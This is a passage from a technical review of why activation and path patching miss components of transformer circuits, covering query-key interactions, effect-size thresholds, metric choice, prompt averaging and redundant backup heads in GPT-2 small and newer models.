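A patch has no effect if the replacement carries the same relevant information as the original. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with longer openings, which moved every name later but kept the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. Reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so position does matter, but the longer openings did not change the aspect of position that these heads encode.

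They expected that aspect to be the distance between S1 and S2. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which breaks the outputs of attention layers into interpretable features, gives evidence that it is instead whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". Its tests included replacing "and" with "alongside". A prompt pair that keeps the name on the same side of "and" could therefore miss the signal, even if it changes many other aspects of position.

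Patching the wrong position can also produce a null result. The induction heads use the key at S1+1, so changing what a previous-token head writes at S1 would not affect that key directly. Patching a single position is sometimes not enough, because the model spreads the information over several tokens.

A third cause is the freezing step in path patching, which gives a score of zero to any earlier head that affects the receiver only through another head.

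#### When the query and key must change together

A head attends strongly when its query matches a key, so changing only one of them may have no effect. Suppose a head has one-dimensional queries and keys, and its score is $q \times k$. If both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching only the clean query or only the clean key into the corrupted run leaves the score at 0.

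| Patch into the corrupted run | $q$ | $k$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean query | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean query and key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a one-dimensional example, the attention score is the product of a query and a key, both of which are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one alone has no effect, although the head needs both. If the corrupted values are both 0.5 instead, the score starts at 0.25. Restoring one input adds 0.25 and restoring both adds 0.75, so the separate effects add up to only two thirds of the joint effect.

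If a head needs two inputs, like the component in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising would find both. The IOI study used noising, so this simple case cannot explain its null results for queries.

Noising has a related problem when the query and key inputs change together. Suppose an induction head's query encodes the repeated name and its key encodes the name that came before. Replacing "John" with "Charlie" in only one of them breaks the match, but replacing it in both creates a new match at the same position, so the head's attention may not change. The three-name prompts avoid this because no name occurs twice.

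The same interaction can mislead methods that learn which parts of a head to keep. Ahmad and colleagues considered a mask value $m$ that mixes clean and corrupted inputs to a head's query-key matrix. With $x$ for clean vectors and $\tilde x$ for corrupted ones, the score becomes proportional to

$$m\, x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \tilde x_j + (1 - m)\, \tilde x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \tilde x_j$$

If the two scores in this sum are similar, lowering $m$ barely changes the result. The penalty for keeping parts then pushes $m$ to zero, even if that part of the matrix is useful on clean inputs. For query-key matrices, the method therefore drops the corrupted term and scales only the clean one.

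### Checks beyond a single patch

Researchers can compare the receiving head's attention pattern before and after the patch, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers. This measures the effect at the head itself, before later components can cancel or compensate for it. For the S-inhibition heads' queries, the equivalent check would be whether their average attention to S2 moves away from 0.51. An unchanged pattern is weaker evidence if the softmax is saturated, with one position already getting nearly all the attention.

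Freezing the attention pattern helps to separate the routes. The researcher changes an earlier head but keeps the later head's attention weights as they were in the clean run. Any effect that still passes through the later head must act through its values, while any effect that disappears depended on its queries or keys.

Patching the query and key separately and then together can detect an interaction. If $f_{qk}$ is the score with each input either corrupted (0) or clean (1), the interaction is

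$$f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00}$$

In the example with $q \times k$, this equals 1, while both separate effects are zero. The check needs only four runs per pair of inputs, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads and positions tested.

### Tracing attention through singular vectors

Franco and Crovella avoid patching in their search altogether. They use the singular value decomposition of a head's query-key matrix, which splits each attention score into a sum of simple products. Leaving aside bias terms and normalisation, the score is

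$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\, (u_n^\top x_i)(v_n^\top x_j)$$

The vectors $u_n$ are directions in the residual stream on the query side, and $v_n$ are the matching directions on the key side. The numbers $\sigma_n$ give the strength of each match. GPT-2 small has 64 terms per head because its queries and keys have 64 dimensions.

Most of the terms turn out to cancel each other. For each pair of positions, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less and keep the rest. Usually 20 or fewer terms remain, often only two or three. They then take the output $o$ of each earlier head and measure how much it contributes along the remaining directions:

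$$c_{\text{query}} = \sum_{n \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_n}\; u_n^\top o_i, \qquad c_{\text{key}} = \sum_{n \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_n}\; v_n^\top o_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of terms they kept. For each side, they keep the smallest group of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution, then repeat the procedure from those heads. This takes one ordinary run of the model per prompt. The method can detect a signal that would be the same on a clean and a corrupted prompt, because it does not compare the two.

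The researchers traced back from the three name mover heads on 256 IOI prompts. On the query side, three S-inhibition heads stood out: 8.6 for both 9.9 and 10.0, and 7.3 and 7.9 for 9.9. When they used the whole residual stream instead of the selected directions, many unrelated heads scored highly and these links were not evident. Keeping only the most frequent connections left 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 published heads that the trace could have reached.

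The trace also found active heads that the original study had not discussed. One of them, head 2.8, attends to the main verb and feeds both previous-token head 4.11 and S-inhibition head 8.6. The original and three-name prompts contain the same verb, so path patching between them might leave much of this head's signal intact. Head 2.8 is therefore a plausible false negative of the original search.

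To test whether the connections matter, Franco and Crovella removed or strengthened the selected signals. Removing a signal made the model worse at the task for almost every connection they tested, and strengthening it generally improved performance. The changes were small, since the residual stream at the receiving head generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 before and after each change.

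This method can miss connections too. It follows a head only when the head gives more than half of its attention to one token. The S-inhibition heads give S2 an average of 0.51 of their attention, so they probably fall below this cutoff on many prompts. Head 5.8 gives S1+1 less than 0.1, so it cannot be followed through that connection. The method also ignores MLP layers and counts only positive contributions to attention, although Franco and Crovella found that negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

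*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) also uses singular vectors to study communication between heads, including the key-based link from head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. Much of its analysis compares weight matrices without running any prompts, which can show that two heads are able to communicate, but not whether they do so on a given prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt.

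### Key and value patching in 2026

#### Attention that persuasive text redirects

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied why language models give up a correct multiple-choice answer after reading a persuasive but false passage. In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect. Replacing its whole output with the output from a prompt without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention pattern and keeping the values raised it by 42.10 points. Most of the effect therefore came from where the head attends.

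The researchers then approximated the head's attention score as the product of a query-side number, a fixed constant and a key-side number. The query-side number was positive on all the prompts they examined and is the same for every answer option, so it affects how sharply the head attends, while the key-side number determines how the options rank. When they added the key-side signal to the keys of a chosen option, the model selected that option more often. Adding it to the values instead had a negligible effect.

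Under this approximation, swapping the query between the two prompts would not change the ranking of the options, but the head would still need its query to distinguish them. Swapping the S-inhibition heads' queries could have given a null result for the same reason.

#### Separate patches in a vision-language model

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a query and key working together. It studies Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. Each image had four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and the question asked for the letter in one of the shapes.

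They copied activations from a source run into a target run with a different image and question. The prompts were built so that each kind of transferred information would produce a different letter. Suppose the target question asks about a star and the source question about a heart:

- Patching the queries of eight heads at the shape word made the model answer with the letter inside the heart in the target image in 81.0% of cases. The queries carried the request.
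- Letting eight heads read the image keys from the source made it answer with the target letter at the place where the source image had a star in 83.1% of cases. The keys carried the layout.
- Patching both made it answer with the target letter at the place where the source image had a heart in 95.0% of cases. Together they determined which panel to read.

The query patch made the model switch to the source's panel in only 8.1% of cases, but it had a large effect of a different kind. The researchers found that effect because they recorded several possible answers. If they had checked only for the switch, the patch would have looked like a near failure.

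Patching the image values of the 16 main heads at the shape word left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these values carry only the panels' locations, which are the same in both images. The null result therefore does not mean the heads do not use their values. A different group of heads reads the letter itself at a later token, and patching their image values made the model give the source image's letter in 93.7% of cases.

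The study also shows how patching too few positions can understate an effect. A group of heads at the final colon carries the chosen location from earlier tokens. Patching the values they read from all earlier tokens moved the answer to the source's panel in 87.5% of cases. Patching only the values from the shape word did so in 47.3%, and patching those from any other single token did so in at most 9.9%.

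In newer models, unlike in GPT-2 small, several heads can share the same keys and values. Each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Overwriting a shared key changes the attention of all four, so the researcher cannot tell which one caused the effect. Gandikota and colleagues therefore left the stored keys unchanged and recomputed one head's attention scores using the source's keys.

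#### A null result with a positive control

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, with $D$ specifying which digit. They wanted to know what the output positions read from the token that contains $D$. Linear readouts of the residual stream at that token recovered quantities such as $N/B^D$ with high accuracy, which suggested that the model computed the answer there in stages.

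To test this, they took the keys and values that the output positions read from that token in every layer and replaced them with those from another prompt. They left the token's own residual stream unchanged. When the other prompt differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, the model kept its original answer in 100% of cases. When it differed only in $D$, the model switched to the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases.

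The result for $D$ shows that the patch works, which makes the null results for $N$ and $B$ much more convincing. The output positions read $D$ through this route, even though the token also contains information about the other two numbers. The experiment replaced keys and values together, so it does not separate their effects.

Testing a single layer would have been misleading, because blocking attention from the output positions to this token in layer 0 alone left accuracy at 99.83%. Blocking layers 0 and 1 lowered it to 73.08%, and blocking all layers lowered it to 32.06%. Darade and Thorat also searched for a sparse circuit and found that $N$ and $B$ reach the output positions mostly through separate routes. The null results therefore apply to the route from the $D$ token, not to the model's use of $N$ and $B$.

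## Small contributions lost to thresholds, metrics and prompts

Patching almost any head changes the score a little, so every circuit search needs a threshold for deciding which effects count. A head can contribute to the behaviour and still have an effect below the threshold.

### Effect-size cut-offs

Wang and colleagues used an arbitrary 2% cut-off to choose the backup name movers, but they report that the exact choice of heads barely changes how the circuit behaves. If the percentage refers to the normal logit difference of 3.56, the cut-off is about 0.07. Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 11.9, had a smaller effect in a later test. With the other name movers and the negative name movers already removed from the circuit, removing either head lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the normal difference. Whether a head meets a 2% cut-off therefore depends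 on which other heads are still active.

Small effects matter most when there are many of them. Suppose eight heads contribute 10% of a behaviour each, another 40 contribute 0.5% each, and the effects simply add. A 2% cut-off keeps the eight large heads but discards the 40 small ones, which together supply 20% of the behaviour. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4% would recover the small heads, but if the measurement error is about as large as their effects, it would also include heads that have no effect.

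Some researchers set the detection threshold relative to the other heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. A few large effects raise this threshold. Suppose a model has 144 heads, of which four have an effect of 20%, one has an effect of 7% and the rest have none. The mean is 0.6% and the standard deviation is 3.3%, so the threshold is 7.3%. The head with the 7% effect goes undetected, although it would pass a fixed threshold of 2%.

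### MLP layers removed singly and together

In the IOI study, knocking out any one of the eleven MLP layers after the first had little effect, but knocking out all eleven lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so that the model preferred the wrong name. Knocking out the first MLP layer alone had a similar effect. A search that tests one layer at a time with a high enough cut-off would drop all eleven later ones.

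Adding up small effects cannot fully explain this result. The total loss of 4.66 averages 0.42 per layer, and a loss of 0.42 is 12% of the normal score. Losses of that size would have been noticeable in the single-layer tests. The other layers may compensate when only one is removed. Removing eleven layers at once may also push the residual stream so far from its usual range that later heads stop working, for reasons largely unrelated to names. Knocking out groups of two, three or four layers would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

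Zhang and Nanda measured a similar gap between joint and separate effects in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embedding, then restored the clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They compared the effect of restoring several neighbouring layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak of the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

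Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible reasons why restoring a window of several layers together can have a larger effect than restoring the layers one at a time. Restoring them together may stop corrupted information from passing between them, or the layers may do something jointly that none can do alone. Either way, the joint effect cannot be attributed to any single layer in the window. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

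### A circuit with 189 heads

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a behaviour in which hardly any single head matters. They gave language models a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after sentences about food and "bar" after film reviews, and then a new sentence to label. Their score was the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. A margin of 1 nat means the correct label is 2.7 times as probable as the other.

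They describe two large groups of heads, readers and brakes, in the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B. Readers attend to labels whose sentences belong to the same class as the new sentence, and collect those labels at the last token of the prompt. Brakes write against the most recent label. Removing any one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads.

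The contrast was sharper in Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads one at a time, and 271 of them changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. The largest single effect was 0.12 nats. Removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. They ranked the heads on one set of prompts and ran the joint test on a fresh set, which matters because measurement noise always puts some heads near the top of a ranking by chance.

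To test how much of the behaviour their circuit covers, they kept only the named heads and the late MLP layers at the last token, and replaced the output of every other head at that token with its output on a similar prompt. They ran earlier positions normally, so the test measures how the model reads the labelled examples but not how it stores them.

| Heads kept at the last token | Change in margin, symbol labels (intact 0.55) | Change in margin, rare-word labels (intact 1.14) |
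|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random set, as large as the 189 | −0.64 | −0.98 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |

Gao and Gao put the result for 79 heads at about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table work out to 49% for symbol labels (pairs such as "foo" and "bar") and 59% for rare-word labels (pairs such as "zorp" and "quil"). The random sets of heads did no better than keeping no heads, so the number of heads does not explain the result.

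Much of the missing margin came from the first 20 layers. Replacing all the unnamed heads there reduced the margin by 0.16 nats for symbol labels and 0.29 for rare ones, which is between 25% and 30% of the intact margin. But when Gao and Gao removed the 640 heads in these layers one at a time, 636 of the removals changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Adding the four largest heads to the circuit still left part of the margin missing. They describe the remainder as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each, like the 40 small heads in the example above but on a larger scale.

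When removing some heads helps and removing others hurts, their separate effects can also be a poor guide to their joint effect. For the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23, the separate effects on rare-label prompts added up to a loss of 0.01 nats, but removing the heads together caused a loss of 0.36 nats. Removing some of these heads helped when done alone but made no difference once the others were gone.

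The final circuit has 189 heads, 110 of which Gao and Gao found only after switching to meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". On prompts with arbitrary labels, these heads attend to the same places but have little effect when tested one at a time. With these heads included, the circuit's margin is more than twice that of the intact model. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But removing the late heads outside the circuit raises the margin, so the circuit leaves out heads that work against the answer. An account of everything the model uses would have to include them.

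#### Minimality without necessary heads

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues count a head as necessary if removing it matters once some other set of heads has been removed. Gao and Gao did not run this conditional test, but they found that no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model. They argue that the right unit here is a population of heads, which they describe by the direction it reads or writes in the residual stream.

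Their argument is that no head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This does not rule out an earlier head that acts indirectly by influencing many later heads that read its output, although the single-head tests found no such head. On the same reasoning, removing the seven largest direct contributors should have lowered the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The result supported this prediction only weakly, with a measured drop of 0.16 nats and a 95% interval from a drop of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24.

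The small heads evidently carry information that the large ones lack. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers, performance fell by 0.89 nats on rare-label prompts and 0.50 on symbol prompts. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced these drops only to 0.46 and 0.44. A search that kept only the strongest readers would therefore lose some of this information as well as some of the effect's strength.

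### How the score hides components

A metric can fail to show a head's effect, however large that effect is inside the model. Zhang and Nanda showed this with the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that "John" became the correct answer, and then restored each head's clean output in the corrupted run. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference, but only 10.7 when they measured the probability of "Mary".

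In the corrupted run, the probability of "Mary" was already down to 0.03 on average. A head that works against "Mary" could lower that average by at most 0.03, because a probability cannot fall below zero. The detection threshold was −0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was missed even though it removed about three quarters of the remaining probability.

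With the three-name prompts from the original study, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. It could hardly fall further, so neither negative name mover was detectable by this score. Both were again detectable by the logit difference, which has no lower bound. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against using probability as the main score.

#### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over prompts cancels opposite effects and dilutes effects that occur on only a few prompts. If an edge has an effect of 10% on one prompt in ten and none on the others, the average is 1%, below the cut-off in the IOI study. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation, but random measurement errors then do not cancel either, so every edge gets a positive score.

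Gao and Gao found that changing the order of the labelled examples left the mean margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the individual prompts. Because these shifts cancelled out in the mean, anyone who looked only at the mean would conclude that order makes no difference and would have little reason to look for the heads that correct for it.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what averaging does when the prompts come from two different tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task that asks which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both of the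 separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. When both kinds of prompt are common, averaging can therefore keep both mechanisms, but it merges them into one circuit. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts rely on.

### What the prompts have in common

Patching cannot reveal information that both prompts share, and this affected an early version of Gao and Gao's test. They replaced the output of the heads outside their 79-head circuit with those heads' output on the next prompt in their data. With symbol labels, that prompt contained the same sentences in the same order under a different pair of labels, so the replacement output still carried information about which examples matched the new sentence. The circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats. After Gao and Gao switched to a different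 prompt with the same labels, the circuit fell short of the intact model by 0.28 nats.

The IOI prompts also share the word "and", and the position signal seems to depend on it. All 15 templates use it to join the two names, and the three-name prompts keep it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how researchers came across its role without comparing prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, on the outputs of the attention layers. In layer 5, they set each feature to zero in turn and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to repeated names that had earlier stood before or after "and".

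The researchers then tested this idea by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". They took the replacements from prompts that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. "Alongside" is also a rarer word in this position, which may account for some of the loss. The result still fits what the induction heads attend to, because they attend to the token after the first mention of the subject, which is "and" when that mention comes just before it.

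A circuit can also omit a head because the prompts don't use it. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and the IOI circuit includes only one of them, 5.5. The autoencoder study found that the other, 5.1, works mainly when at least two tokens in a row repeat. Its average attention to the expected token rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 when the researchers lengthened the repeated sequence, while 5.5 was already at 0.7 for short sequences. IOI prompts usually repeat only the name, which may explain why 5.1 is missing from the circuit. Its absence doesn't mean that it does no induction.

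The same study estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two unrelated things. One example is head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit. In tests on copying digits and on completing web addresses, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer.

#### Choosing which token to corrupt

The choice of corrupted token changes which heads the test detects, even with the same clean prompts. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and used the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, almost every version of the test found all three name movers. They suggest that the first change traces which name is the answer and where it stands, while the second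 traces where the model processes the names. They recommend trying several corrupted tokens.

The type of corruption can also change whether a head appears to help or harm. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", head 0.10 appeared harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise unlike anything the model processed in training disrupts its normal workings, and they prefer to swap in real names.

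#### Scoring positions separately

Unlike the manual IOI study, many automated searches, including the one by Bayat Makou and colleagues, give each connection a single score for the whole prompt. If a connection helps at one token and hurts at another, the two effects can cancel in that score, just as effects can cancel across prompts.

Position-aware discovery avoids this by scoring each position separately, but that leaves many more components to score. In the IOI study, there were roughly 2,400 head-position pairs instead of 144 heads. The scores also get smaller. A head with a total effect of 3% that acts equally at three positions scores 1% at each, so a 2% cut-off that would keep the whole head excludes it at every position. The researcher also has to match positions between prompts of different lengths, for example by their role in the sentence.

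A circuit found for one object position can be much less faithful at another. In the box task, Rai and colleagues used prompts that list several objects and ask about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their edges (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%.

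### Circuits that change from prompt to prompt

Rai and colleagues then compared circuits across 32 variants of four tasks, which they wrote by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For IOI, for example, they used three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They checked whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another, allowing for random variation. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs had both circuits transfer.

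The researchers interpret this as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. The seven pairs without any transfer best support that interpretation. When the researchers grouped prompts by their edge scores without knowing which variant each prompt belonged to, the two variants in each of these seven pairs mostly fell into different groups. For the other pairs, the circuits from this grouping were not consistently more distinct than those from a random split. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, or both kinds of prompt may use the same components while one kind exposes fewer of them. In the second case, the transfer would fail because of false negatives in one circuit, not because there is a second mechanism.

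Bayat Makou and colleagues compared rare and common tokens and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They ran three searches for each of five conditions in five models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, but edges found under only one condition also helped under the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

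They conclude that each run of the search returns one of many workable circuits from a single mechanism. Many edges are individually dispensable, and small differences in the data can change which ones ACDC keeps. They suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a stable circuit, but it can discard an edge that the model uses if the search finds it only occasionally. A researcher looking for missed components would do better to collect every edge that appears in any run and test the rare ones separately.

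The two studies do not contradict each other. Changing token frequency leaves the steps of a copying task the same, while adding a third person to an IOI prompt changes what the model has to work out. In both cases, comparing edge lists is not enough to tell different mechanisms from different samples of the same mechanism. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative.

#### Variation between trained models

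Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change a test's result. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on a labelling task in which examples were reliable only if some label occurred more than once. In four models that learned the task, one direction in the residual stream indicated whether a label had repeated. They pushed activations both ways along this direction and looked for an effect more than 3 nats larger than that of a random push. One model showed such an effect both ways, two showed it only one way, and the fourth, which had trained for half as long, showed it neither way. A null result from any one of these models would not have reliably predicted the results for the others.

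#### Tracing one prompt at a time

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses ACC++, which avoids averaging by tracing each prompt separately. Like Franco and Crovella's method, ACC++ uses the singular vectors of a head's query-key matrix and needs no corrupted prompt. It splits the output of every earlier component into pieces along these vectors, ranks the pieces by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become connections in the circuit.

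On IOI in GPT-2 small, these circuits have 85 nodes on average and form distinct clusters. The clusters there depend strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they depend strongly on smaller changes in wording. Heads receive different signals in different clusters, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the indirect object. On prompts translated into several languages, the models mostly reuse the same components but often send language-specific signals between them, so these circuits would look alike if described only as lists of heads.

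ACC++ can also miss small contributors. It removes pieces only until the attention falls below the threshold, so it does not list weaker pieces that also support the attention. Its connections explain where heads attend, so it would not show a connection from a component that affects a later head only through that head's values. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads influence the S-inhibition heads mainly through values.

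## Redundant components and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. That ablation alone would suggest that the model hardly uses the name movers, even though they normally do most of the copying.

### The backup name movers

After the removal, heads that had slightly favoured the correct name became its main contributors. Some of them were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit, and the researchers chose the eight backups from the rest. The negative name movers now opposed the correct name less, and one of them, head 10.7, supported it.

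The eight backups behave differently. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to "Mary" and copy the name, much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and write both names. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly writes "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", and the paper describes it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing against it.

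Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed their output when 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 were removed. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so 9.6 and 9.9 cannot affect their output, and 10.0 is a layer later. Their measured effect can change only because later MLP layers and the final normalisation treat the same output differently. Both heads were already writing this output when the first search missed them, so they may be ordinary false negatives whose effects were too small to notice.

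Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. They did not establish the cause or the mechanism.

### When one of several causes is enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces such surprises to the idea of causation behind intervention experiments, that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. In an example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this definition neither is a cause.

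In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and expects a simple ablation to reveal the first cause but not the backup. In the IOI circuit, a simple ablation barely revealed even the first cause, the name movers. Finding them required path patching, which freezes the other heads.

Once a researcher knows the first cause, they can remove it and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. When a behavior is overdetermined, the researcher has no first cause to start from and may have to test sets of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so an exhaustive search takes a lot of compute even without MLP layers or token positions.

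Mueller objects to missing a few redundant components for the sake of a faster search, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds. But Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Similar components usually add to each other's effect, so removing one still makes some difference.

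#### Dependence that does not carry through a chain

Mueller's second problem is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive along a chain of causes. In one example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

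One component can strongly influence a second, and the second can strongly influence the output, even though removing the first barely changes the output. This can happen when the first component also triggers something that cancels the second one's effect. In such a chain, the output is guaranteed to depend on the first component if every path from the first component to the output passes through the second, and the first can set the second to any of its possible values. Mueller expects individual heads and neurons to meet these conditions rarely, because many parallel routes connect them.

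A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can therefore leave intermediate steps unexplained. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A previously found circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's prediction, and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

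The new search also returned features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the chosen texts more than the general mechanism. Including every local influence would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends using more varied prompts to decide which ones to keep.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe redundancy with three kinds of logic gate. Each gate has one receiving component and several senders:

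- In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all the senders are.
- In an OR gate, any one sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately to a sum.

They built all three into a small transformer with two attention heads. Corrupting a head sets its output to zero.

| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
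|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Finds it | Misses it |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Misses it | Finds it |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Finds it | Finds it |

Noising one head shows the difference between the first two output columns, and denoising one head shows the difference between the last two. In the cases marked as misses, ACDC and mask learning still keep one of the two heads, as in Conmy and colleagues' toy model, while gradient estimates detect neither.

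Chen and colleagues attribute most incompleteness to OR gates, because most circuit searches use noising, which can miss the connections to these gates. They propose running each search with both noising and denoising. Connections found only by noising are then assigned to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches must return about the same number of connections, or the method will mistake many ADDER connections for AND or OR connections.

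Chen and colleagues tested this with ACDC, a gradient method, and a mask method on three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit reduced performance more than removing a noising circuit, which suggests that the combined circuits left fewer alternative paths in the model. When run in isolation, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits and more faithful than those from denoising alone.

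The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. The researchers extracted 30 circuits per method with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between each pair. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, pairs of noising circuits differed on 21.8 more connections than pairs of combined circuits under ACDC, and on 89.6 more under the mask method. This supports the idea that a noising search keeps an arbitrary member of each redundant group.

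The OR gates in the IOI circuit mostly join heads of the same class, such as the several induction heads that feed an S-inhibition head. AND gates tend to join heads of different classes, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits are no more faithful than existing ones.

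This scheme does not fully account for dormant backups. Both senders of an OR gate are active on the clean prompt, so restoring either one restores the behaviour. A backup name mover does little on the clean prompt because the name movers are already active. Denoising the backup would patch its weak output into the corrupted run, which might change little. Noising it would also change little, because the name movers remain intact. Using both methods can therefore still miss the backup.

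### Early studies of self-repair

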